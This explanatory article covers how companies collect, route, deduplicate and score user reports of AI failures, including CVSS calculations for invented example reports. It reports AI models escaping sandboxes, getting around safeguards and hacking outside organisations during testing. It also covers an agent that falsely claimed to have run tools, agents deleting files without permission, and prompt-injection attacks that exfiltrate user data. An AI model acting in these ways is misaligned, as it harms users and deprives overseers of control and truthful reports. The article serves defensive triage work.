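# Triage and Severity Scoring of User-Reported AI Model Failures

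## What user reports contain and what triage decides

Companies triage user-reported AI failures by deciding which reports to investigate first, which to pass to another team or firm, and which to close. A report is any message that an AI system did something wrong, from a click on a thumbs-down button to a long write-up by a security researcher. The term triage comes from medicine, where staff rank patients by urgency because they cannot treat everyone at once. AI companies have a similar shortage of investigators. In addition, the company that trains a model (the developer) is often not the company that offers it to users in a product (the deployer), so a report can reach a firm that cannot fix the problem.

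### Where reports come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under frontier AI laws, lists the main channels through which it may learn of a possible safety incident: automated monitoring, its own employees, support tickets, public reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. An internal incident response plan then governs what staff do with the information. For most AI products, the feedback button under each answer and the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for faults they find, are also important channels.

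Few users press feedback buttons, even though doing so takes almost no effort. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. Users express dissatisfaction far more often in the conversations themselves, by correcting the model or asking again. In a set of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. A language model assigned those labels, so these percentages are estimates, and they count conversations, whereas the 1–3% figure counts users. Even so, the gap suggests that most dissatisfaction is never reported through feedback buttons.

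*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that what users write in a conversation is useful, although many researchers regard it as too noisy. Models revised answers with and without the user's feedback, and the revisions made with feedback fixed the specific problem significantly more often. Language models acting as judges frequently missed the fix and preferred the worse answer. Some of the apparent noise therefore comes from the judging, and a company that relies on a model to decide which complaints have substance may discard valid ones.

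Bug bounties are at the other end of the scale of effort. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, 495 people took part in a bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the judging of each report as a small peer review. The panel asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel returned most reports at the first stage, usually because they showed another example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. Payment also affected what participants submitted. When the panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, participants found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards by hiding the user's intent).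 The panel withdrew the award for jailbreaks by the end of the first day.

Reports from such different channels are hard to compare because each channel leaves out something different. A thumbs-down is attached to a conversation but gives no reason. A support ticket describes what happened, but often without the details an engineer needs. Purpose-built forms can also miss details. To identify the AI system at fault, most of the twelve reporting systems surveyed in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ask only for the model's name, or rely on free text for details such as its version and the product through which the user reached it. A bounty report usually has the best evidence, but only on subjects the bounty pays for. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the size of a problem, since a hundred thumbs-down clicks and one careful write-up may concern the same fault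 or unrelated ones.

### Flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability

Flaw is the broadest term. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw exists whether or not it has hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

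Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. In practice, the two differ by intent. The *FLARE-AI* reporting form has a yes/no question on whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and if the answer is yes, the flaw is a vulnerability. Much harm happens without bad intent. McGregor and colleagues point to two cases in which lawyers filed court documents citing case law that a language model had made up. The lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed, although nobody had attacked the model.

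Definitions of "incident" differ. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, requires actual harm of one of four kinds: to people's health, including their mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or legal protections of fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or to property, communities or the environment. Longpre and colleagues, unlike the OECD, also count a breach of a company's own usage policy that hurts nobody. The OECD paper classes near misses as hazards. Under its definitions, small incidents can also add up to a serious one, which triage staff will miss if they look at each report separately.

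Deciding how urgent a report is requires distinguishing four quantities, since none of these terms determines urgency. Suppose the assistant on a supermarket's website sometimes recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which produces chlorine gas.

- Severity is how bad the consequences are or could be. Chlorine can injure or kill, so severity is high.
- Likelihood is how often the failure occurs in use. Say it occurs in one of every 10,000 answers about cleaning.
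- Exposure is how many people or uses the failure can reach. With 200,000 cleaning questions a week, the assistant gives the dangerous advice about 20 times a week.
- Priority is the report's place in the queue. It depends on the other three and on what the company can do: if an engineer can block the advice within the hour, there is little reason to let anything go ahead of it.

If every answer about the shop's hours gave the wrong closing time, the scores would be reversed, with near-certain likelihood, wide exposure and trivial severity. These quantities are easy to confuse. Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of probability and severity, but their example, a chemical plant that is riskier in a densely populated area, is about exposure.

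### How model failures differ from software bugs

Reports about AI models often can't be checked in the same way as conventional bug reports. Some faults in conventional software are intermittent, but an engineer can usually repeat the steps in the report, see the program fail and compare the result with a specification.

User-reported failures can be hard to reproduce, partly because a model's outputs vary between runs even when the prompt is identical. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from four open-source projects for building or running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In all 255, the fault appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of response and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, handled it badly. Reproducing such a fault may require the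 same long conversation, the same files and the same sequence of model outputs. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team spent about 150 hours reproducing 43 harness bugs by hand, or about three and a half hours each.

A failed attempt to reproduce a report is weak evidence against it. If a failure occurs once in 200 runs, a tester who makes ten independent attempts will see no failure about 95% of the time (0.995 to the power of 10). The tester would need roughly 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming they have recreated the user's conditions exactly.

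Users may also fail to notice that anything went wrong. The most common symptom Chen and colleagues found, in 108 of the 255 cases, was the silent error, in which the agent appears to finish its work but the result is wrong. In one case, a coding agent described in detail how it had checked a web page with the browser's developer tools, although it had no access to those tools and had never run them. The user could establish this only by comparing the agent's account with the permissions and the log. The sample covers publicly discussed reports, so it contains only the silent errors that somebody eventually caught.

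People also disagree about what the model should have done. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show a system violated its purpose unless the developer has stated that purpose. At DEF CON, OLMo's documentation claimed support for all common uses of a language model. On that basis, one participant submitted a report showing that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and resolved it by changing the documentation to rule out legal advice, but the model's behavior stayed the same. Whether that counts as a repair depends on who reads the documentation, and most users of a consumer chatbot don't read it.

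Triage staff also cannot always judge harm from the output alone, so a report that contains only the model's words may lack the information needed to determine its severity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. It contrasts this with dangers such as cyberattacks, which evaluators can assess for all users together. For example, advice on fasting that does a healthy adult no harm can put someone with diabetes in hospital. The DEF CON judges had a similar difficulty, since some answers were harmful or harmless depending on the state of mind of the person asking, and others were illegal in one country and celebrated in another.

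Symptoms are a poor guide to causes. Chen and colleagues sorted the model behaviours behind their 255 cases into eight types, and seven of the eight led to crashes. One type of behaviour can also produce different symptoms. When a model passed an unexpected value to a tool, the result was a crash in 19 cases, an endless loop of retries in another 19, a raw error message in 14 and a silent error or a hang in the remaining 10, depending on how the harness dealt with it. Staff who group reports by what users saw will therefore put unrelated faults together and spread reports of the same fault across several groups.

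The uncertainty leads to disagreement about who should fix the problem. In 168 of the 255 cases, users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed 39 to the model. In another 116, they joined the discussion without settling where a fix belonged. At DEF CON, the judges had assumed that the safety filter guaranteed a refusal when it detected a harmful request. While processing reports, they discovered that it was more permissive and only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. Many of the reports about harmful answers therefore reflected, at least in part, one decision about how to connect the filter to OLMo.

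### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September 2026 Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, who described models that got around safeguards, hijacked websites or escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them.

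These episodes surfaced mainly through internal testing and the companies' own investigations, not user reports. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would be hazards at most under the OECD's definitions. Some happened outside the laboratory, including one in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

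The volume of testing explains much of the number. Anthropic and other companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Mills cites experiments in which one Anthropic model tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs when it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 episodes. Testing at this volume can also turn up serious events that are much rarer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Three cases in that many runs is a rate of about one in 47,000.

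For user reports, the figure matters mainly because it shows how much other work competes for investigators' time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had gone more slowly than it would have liked. Where the same specialists handle test results and outside complaints, a parent's message is in the same queue as thousands of log entries.

### Six example reports

Methods for scoring reports come from fields as different as software security and drug safety. Applying them all to the same reports makes them easier to compare, so the six reports below were invented for this purpose.

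1. Mail leak: a security researcher shows that a hostile email can make an AI assistant send out another user's mail. The victim does not have to click on anything.
2. Self-harm reply: a parent reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm late in a long conversation. Nobody has reproduced the reply.
3. Dosage error: nine users in four countries report that an assistant gave them wrong drug doses. All the errors occurred in one language.
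4. Deleted files: three users say that an AI agent deleted their files. According to all three, it had no permission to do so.
5. Coding decline: 400 thumbs-downs on coding answers follow a model update. The clicks carry no explanation of what went wrong.
6. System prompt leak: a polished report shows that a user can extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a deployer gives the model. The write-up documents no harm to anyone.

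The basic definitions only partly sort these reports. The mail leak and the system prompt leak are both vulnerabilities, because an attacker could use either, but they differ greatly in what the attacker would gain. The deleted files are an incident if the three users are right, since lost data is harm to property. The dosage error is a hazard until someone takes a wrong dose, and nine messages about wrong answers are not enough to tell whether anyone has. The classification of the self-harm reply depends on what happened to the child afterwards as well as on what the chatbot wrote. The coding decline may involve no flaw, if users merely dislike a new style of answer, or it may be the first sign of silent errors in code that people are already using.

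## Taking in reports and routing them

Intake is the step where a company collects a report and records enough detail for someone to act on it. Routing is deciding which team or other company handles it next. Errors at this stage are serious because specialists cannot assess reports they never receive.

### What a triager needs to know

A message such as "your chatbot gave my mother dangerous advice" contains almost nothing that a triager can use. To investigate it, the triager needs to know:

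- which model and version produced the answer, and in which mode;
- how the user reached it, for example through the developer's website or another company's product;
- the full transcript, including any files and tool calls;
- how many times the reporter tried, and how many of those attempts failed;
- whether anyone has already come to harm;
- whether the flaw is already public, since attackers can copy a published method at once.

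The first two matter because one name can cover many systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and that people also use it inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers also wanted to know the reporter's country, because legal duties differ between countries.

The best evidence on which details help engineers comes from a survey that long predates chatbots. For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce a fault, 83% ranked them among the three most helpful items. The figure was 57% for stack traces, which list what a program was executing when it crashed, and 51% for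 test cases, which trigger the fault on demand. No developer ranked the reporter's own severity rating in the top three.

Reporters mostly knew what developers wanted. Their ranking of the items correlated strongly with the developers' ranking (0.84), but what they supplied was uncorrelated with the developers' ranking (−0.04). The useful items were hard to produce. Of the reporters who had supplied test cases, 75% ranked them among the three most difficult items, and 51% said the same of steps to reproduce. Instructions to "include more detail" are therefore unlikely to help much, and Bettenburg and colleagues recommended tools that record the details automatically.

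AI companies can often collect this information themselves, because their servers may already hold the transcript, the version and the tool calls. If the report button attaches a session identifier, the user does not have to reconstruct them. The survey's findings do not fully apply to AI models, because they are the opinions of people who repair conventional software. Only 12% of those who had used the version number rated it highly, but it is likely to matter more for a model whose behaviour changes with each update.

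Strict evidence rules can also exclude valid reports. Anthropic pays no bug bounty if a report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. That is reasonable for paid research, but a parent who saw one harmful reply could not meet the same standard.

### How much to ask

Asking for everything on the list makes a form long. Longpre and colleagues consulted security researchers, who feared from experience that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, but the study did not measure how many people abandon a form.

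The forms used by the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey differ widely in length. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the American research organisation MITRE, has 53. Longer forms do not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's separate form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields but covers 8 kinds, while its Bugcrowd form covers 11. In the survey, only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle software vulnerabilities, ask whether the flaw is already public. Organisations that receive reports called this information critical for setting priorities.

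After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form that opens with three yes/no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers, on whether harm has occurred and whether bad intent was involved, sort reports into four types. Harm is classed as a security incident if there was bad intent and as a real-world incident if there was not. If no harm has occurred, the answer about intent separates vulnerabilities from hazards. Later questions depend on the type, so a user reporting bad medical advice does not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

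The form requires six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters with more information can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw and the results of repeated trials. The form also separates severity for an individual from severity for society, because a model's tendency to flatter users may look minor in one conversation but serious across millions.

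Security researchers tested early versions of the form by filing flaws they had already found, and their difficulties led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. No one has yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up triage, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work. The opening questions also rely on the reporter's knowledge. A user who received a wrong dose for a relative may not know whether the relative took it. If the relative did take it, a forced "no" would misclassify an incident as a hazard.

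### What each channel accepts

Most companies publish a scope for each reporting channel, which sorts reports before anyone reads them. OpenAI (2025) limits its policy on CVE identifiers, the security industry's reference numbers for known vulnerabilities, to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. The policy excludes model behaviour and content, including jailbreaks, hallucinations (invented facts) and ways around usage policies, and directs people to other channels for those. OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty with its own scope. Even for technical flaws, OpenAI will generally not reserve a CVE number if the problem is on its servers. Many faults in a hosted chatbot will therefore not appear in the public list, however serious they are.

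Exclusions of this kind are common. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, and only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. For each type of problem, the table shows how often the policies that named it accepted or excluded it.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
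|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer problems that resemble conventional security breaches. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says that model safety issues are not separate faults that an engineer can fix directly. These are good reasons not to pay a bounty, which rewards a specific finding, but much weaker reasons for giving users nowhere to report these problems.

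Eight vendors, including OpenAI, offer an unpaid alternative such as a web form or a safety email address. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted these issues as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

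### Reports that fall between teams

Separate channels work if the reporter can tell which one applies, and sometimes even the company's own staff can't. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude in which planted instructions made the model collect a user's data and upload it to the attacker's account. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published the attack, the company told him the attack was in scope. By his account, quoted in TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, the company said that it should not have closed the report and that there had been a "process hiccup".

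The failure was both a behaviour problem, because the model obeyed instructions it should have ignored, and a security problem, because private data left the user's account. Anthropic asks people to send model safety issues and jailbreaks to a separate email address, so a researcher who chooses the wrong channel may have to start again.

The two categories have no agreed boundary. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful exploitation and fixable by specific technical means. It counts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, as vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's CVE policy makes no exception for them.

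A single intake moves the routing decision from the reporter to the company. Every report goes to one place and receives one record, and staff then assign it to one or more teams. A wrong assignment then leads to an internal transfer instead of a lost report. This works only if teams must pass on reports they consider outside their remit instead of closing them. The *FLARE-AI* design uses the kind of impact to route reports to security, privacy, safeguards or user support, and uses the reporter's country to bring in the right compliance staff.

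The same problem arises between companies, since a deployer often cannot change the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that deployers either forward relevant reports to the developer or tell users which model they rely on and where to report its flaws. Flaws can also recur in models with similar training data or designs. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposed shared centre that would pass findings to every affected developer. The *FLARE-AI* form partly does this by letting a reporter send one machine-readable report to several recipients.

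A single intake for many kinds of reports has more to sort, and some of it is worthless. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid machine-written submissions led Google to stop accepting product vulnerability reports through that program. A single intake therefore needs staff who can recognise a security flaw, a medical danger and a billing complaint, at least well enough to pass each one on.

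### Merging duplicates

Keeping the first report of a problem and closing the duplicates is simple, but it loses useful information. Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008), in *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, studied the bug database of Eclipse, a programming tool, in which 16,511 main reports had 27,838 duplicates. Combining each main report with its duplicates added, on average, 1.4 reporters, 0.6 operating systems and 0.5 software versions. Adding duplicates to the training data also improved predictions of which developer should fix a bug. The better of two methods included the right developer among its top five suggestions 56% of the time, up from 51%.

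Duplicate counts also need care, because one person can file many copies of a report. One Eclipse user, probably a tester with an automatic tool, filed 40 copies within a minute. Another 521 duplicates probably came from people who pressed the submit button more than once. By contrast, 33 different users reported one memory fault over almost 900 days. A merged record should therefore count distinct people separately from messages, and preserve the version, language, country and circumstances of each case.

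Linking reports of AI failures is safer than merging them irreversibly, because the same symptom often has different causes. Security researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that software should detect reports with similar meanings, since small changes in a prompt could otherwise fill a queue with near-copies. Such software can suggest links, but staff need to be able to separate the reports again if an engineer later finds two faults.

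Under its bounty rules, Anthropic rewards only the first of several duplicate reports. This discourages people from filing the same finding repeatedly, but it also gives a second researcher little reason to supply details missing from the first report.

### Illegal and private material

The usual request to attach evidence is dangerous when the evidence is child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting it may be a crime even if the person only wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, although Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

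Child safety organisations proposed that reporters send prompts and images to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The developer would receive a separate report that names the model and states that such a risk exists, but leaves out the material. The stricter *FLARE-AI* form stops the ordinary submission and directs reporters to the authorities if they answer "yes" to its third question. This lowers the risk of spreading illegal images, but the developer may learn of the flaw later or not at all unless the authorities or the reporter pass on a warning. Because some people will choose the wrong category, the form shows the same guidance when they select harms to children or human rights.

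An investigator may need the transcript of an ordinary conversation that contains medical details, passwords or information about other people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to use no more than its purpose requires, with extra protection for health data. A complaint about one answer does not automatically justify reading a user's entire history, and the company may already have deleted the conversation under its own retention rules. Triage staff can ask permission to open the relevant session, limit access to those handling the case and remove identifying details before sending it to another team. The *FLARE-AI* design similarly includes automatic scans for personal information and gives developers fuller technical details than it gives public databases.

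### Routing the six example reports

With a single intake, the six reports might go to the following teams. The report types come from the *FLARE-AI* form and are assigned based on what the reporters know so far.

| Report | Type | Lead team | First thing to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail leak | Vulnerability | Security, with model safety | Is the method public, and has anyone used it? |
| Self-harm reply | Possible incident | Model safety | Is the child safe now? |
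| Dosage error | Hazard | Model safety, with a medical reviewer | Did anyone take a wrong dose? |
| Deleted files | Incident | Agent product team, with security | What do the permission settings and logs show? |
| Coding decline | Not yet clear | Model quality | Do the clicks come from many users and one version? |
| System prompt leak | Vulnerability | Security at the deployer | Does the prompt contain passwords or private data? |

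The mail leak most resembles Rehberger's case, and two teams should handle it from the start. Security staff can restrict what the assistant can send while model specialists work on how it responds to hostile emails. The report of the system prompt leak is well written, so it would probably enter a security queue easily, but the deployer wrote the prompt and can judge better than the developer what the leak exposes.

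The self-harm reply would fit poorly in a bounty programme because the parent can't reproduce it and many policies exclude harmful output. Support staff are likely to see it first, and they need a direct route to someone trained to respond to a family in crisis. That contact should not wait for a transcript or proof that the model was at fault.

Nobody has described the coding decline in words, so a person or an automatic alert has to turn 400 clicks into a report. The dosage error is easier to miss. If support offices in four countries each receive two or three complaints, every office may treat them as isolated mistakes. Staff can notice that the cases share a language only if all nine reach the same system and someone has recorded the language of each conversation.

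## Scoring severity with software security methods

Security teams have used shared scoring methods since the 2000s, and AI companies that receive vulnerability reports often adopt them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a vulnerability is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) guides an analyst to a recommended action. All three are designed for cases with an attacker, but four of the six example reports do not involve one.

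### The CVSS v3.1 formula

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, specifies the newest version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Version 3.1, from 2019, is still the most widely accepted. Both versions produce a score from 0 to 10 with a label. Scores above 0 are labeled Low, rising to Medium at 4, High at 7, and Critical at 9.

In v3.1, an assessor chooses values for eight base metrics, and all but one of them carry numerical weights.

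| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
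| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component's security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If Scope is changed, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database, sets out the calculation in four steps:

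1. Combine the three losses: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
2. Calculate Impact. If Scope is unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. If it is changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15.
3. Calculate Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction.
4. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise, add Impact and Exploitability, multiply by 1.08 if Scope is changed, cap the result at 10 and round up to one decimal place.

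The first step makes each further loss add less than the one before. One high loss gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. A vulnerability with unchanged Scope can score at most 9.8, so a score of 10 requires a changed Scope.

### Three of the example reports

The calculations below assume the easiest possible attack, one made over the internet with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the victim. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 in every row.

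| Report | ISS | Impact | Total | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail leak, high confidentiality loss, Scope unchanged | 0.56 | 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 (High) |
| Mail leak, high confidentiality loss, Scope changed | 0.56 | 3.993 | 7.880 × 1.08 = 8.510 | 8.6 (High) |
| System prompt leak, low confidentiality loss | 0.22 | 1.412 | 5.299 | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Self-harm reply, no loss of any kind | 0 | 0 | Not calculated | 0.0 (None) |

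The second row comes to 8.6 and not 8.5 because the formula always rounds up.

A queue sorted by these scores would put the system prompt leak, which has no documented victim, ahead of a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm. The chatbot correctly scores 0.0 under the formula because it disclosed no secrets, nobody tampered with its data and it stayed online. Impact is therefore zero, and the fourth step sets the whole score to zero. A 0.0 can mean either that a flaw is harmless or that CVSS does not cover it. A company that uses CVSS in a mixed queue should therefore record "not applicable" for reports it does not cover.

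The same applies to the dosage error and the coding decline. The deleted files are less obvious, since the users did lose data. However, FIRST counts only the negative outcomes of a successful exploit, and by the users' account no attacker was involved. An assessor could score the report only if a hostile document or website turned out to have triggered the deletion.

Even the two security reports' scores depend on facts that the write-ups may omit. FIRST classes a confidentiality loss as high even if the attacker obtains only some restricted information, provided that its disclosure has a direct, serious impact, as with an administrator's password. A system prompt containing such a password would score 7.5, the same as the mail leak. The mail leak could score lower if the assistant reads the hostile email only when the victim asks for an inbox summary, because an assessor might then choose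 "Required" for User Interaction. Exploitability would fall to 2.835 and the score to 6.5, which is Medium.

The mail leak closely resembles EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a user's data. The record on GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, contains two official ratings. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), with Scope changed and a low loss of integrity. NVD scored it 7.5 (High), with Scope unchanged and no loss of integrity. They agreed on the other six metrics. Changing Scope alone raises NVD's score to 8.6, and adding the integrity loss raises it to 9.3.

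### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS 4.0 has eleven base metrics. A new one, Attack Requirements, covers deployment conditions that may cause an attack to succeed only occasionally, such as a race between two processes. An attack on a language model that works in one run out of twenty loosely fits this metric, although its unreliability comes from the model, not the deployment. User Interaction now has a middle value, "Passive", for victims who only use the system normally. This value would suit an email leak that begins with a user's request for a summary.

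CVSS version 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with two sets of ratings. Assessors rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system affected. They must still decide what counts as a separate system. Under FIRST's rule, a database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker. A mailbox that people also open in an ordinary mail program seems to be separate from the AI assistant that uses it, but a company that sells the two as one product could argue that they are a single system.

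The scoring method is also new. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of comparable severity, called MacroVectors. Experts compared representative combinations from these sets, and FIRST used their comparisons to rank all 270 sets from least to most severe. The experts then set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, keeping them compatible with version 3. A lookup table gives the score for each set.

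The sets come from six groups of metrics, each with two or three levels:

- how easily an attacker can reach the system (three levels);
- how complex the attack is and what conditions it needs (two);
- the losses in the vulnerable system (three);
- the losses in other systems (three);
- whether attackers already use the flaw (three);
- whether the losses affect something the organisation particularly needs (two).

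The third and sixth groups depend on each other and together allow only five combinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets.

The table gives the score for the most severe combination in each set. For any other combination, the calculator works out how far down the set the combination lies in each group, as a fraction of the set's depth, and multiplies that fraction by the gap to the next lower set's score. It then subtracts the average of these amounts from the table's score. For example, a combination in a set scored 8.0 might be halfway down in one group, where the next lower set scores one point less, and at the top in the other four (counting the joint pair as one). The reduction is then 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1, so the combination scores 7.9.

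Version 4.0 also introduced a Safety metric, but it would not raise the published base score of the self-harm reply. The metric covers predictable injuries that are at least "marginal" under an industrial safety standard, which defines that level as major injuries to one or more people. A vendor can record Safety as a supplemental metric, which never changes the score. An organisation that uses the product can enter it as an environmental metric, which raises only that organisation's own adjusted score.

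In both places, the injury must result from someone exploiting a vulnerability, so the metric covers an attack that stops an insulin pump but not a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in an ordinary conversation, however badly the user is hurt. FIRST also lists threats to life and the number of customers affected among the factors organisations must consider outside CVSS.

### How well assessors agree

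A shared scale is useful only if different people give the same flaw similar scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this for version 3.1 with 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each scored four of eight flaws from short written descriptions.

Participants agreed least about Scope. The researchers tested it on five vulnerabilities, and for each one about 60% of participants chose "Unchanged" and 40% chose "Changed". Agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. EchoLeak is an example of how such disagreement can affect a published score.

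Participants also disagreed about User Interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page that runs when a victim visits. FIRST's examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Assessors of the mail leak would similarly have to decide whether a request for a summary counts as user interaction.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws from the same descriptions. At least one severity label changed for 68% of them. Depending on the flaw, about 35% to 55% of participants changed their rating.

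Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experienced assessors had called problematic, so disagreement across all vulnerabilities is probably lower. Participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Inexperience does not seem to explain the disagreement, since years of work with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents during an assessment did somewhat better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. An AI company could therefore gain more from a short written guide to recurring cases, such as whether an assistant and a mailbox count as one system, than from hiring more senior assessors.

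Missing information also leads to disagreement. NVD staff assume the worst case when a public description lacks details, and they give a vulnerability with no details at all a 10.0. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Narratives Mislead* that assessors should instead score only what a report supports. The choice matters for user reports because they are often vague. Under NVD's rule, a one-line claim that an assistant "leaks data" could outrank a careful account of a moderate flaw.

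Feng and colleagues also compared two published scores for each of four bug bounty reports and found that they differed in three. The largest gap concerned software that let someone change an account's email address without a password. The bounty platform's score was 8.1 and NVD's was 3.5. The higher score included a full takeover of the account, which the reporter had never claimed. Four reports cannot establish how common such gaps are, but the example shows how much depends on whether an assessor scores the demonstrated damage or what might follow from it. (Language models make similar mistakes when they assign CVSS scores.)

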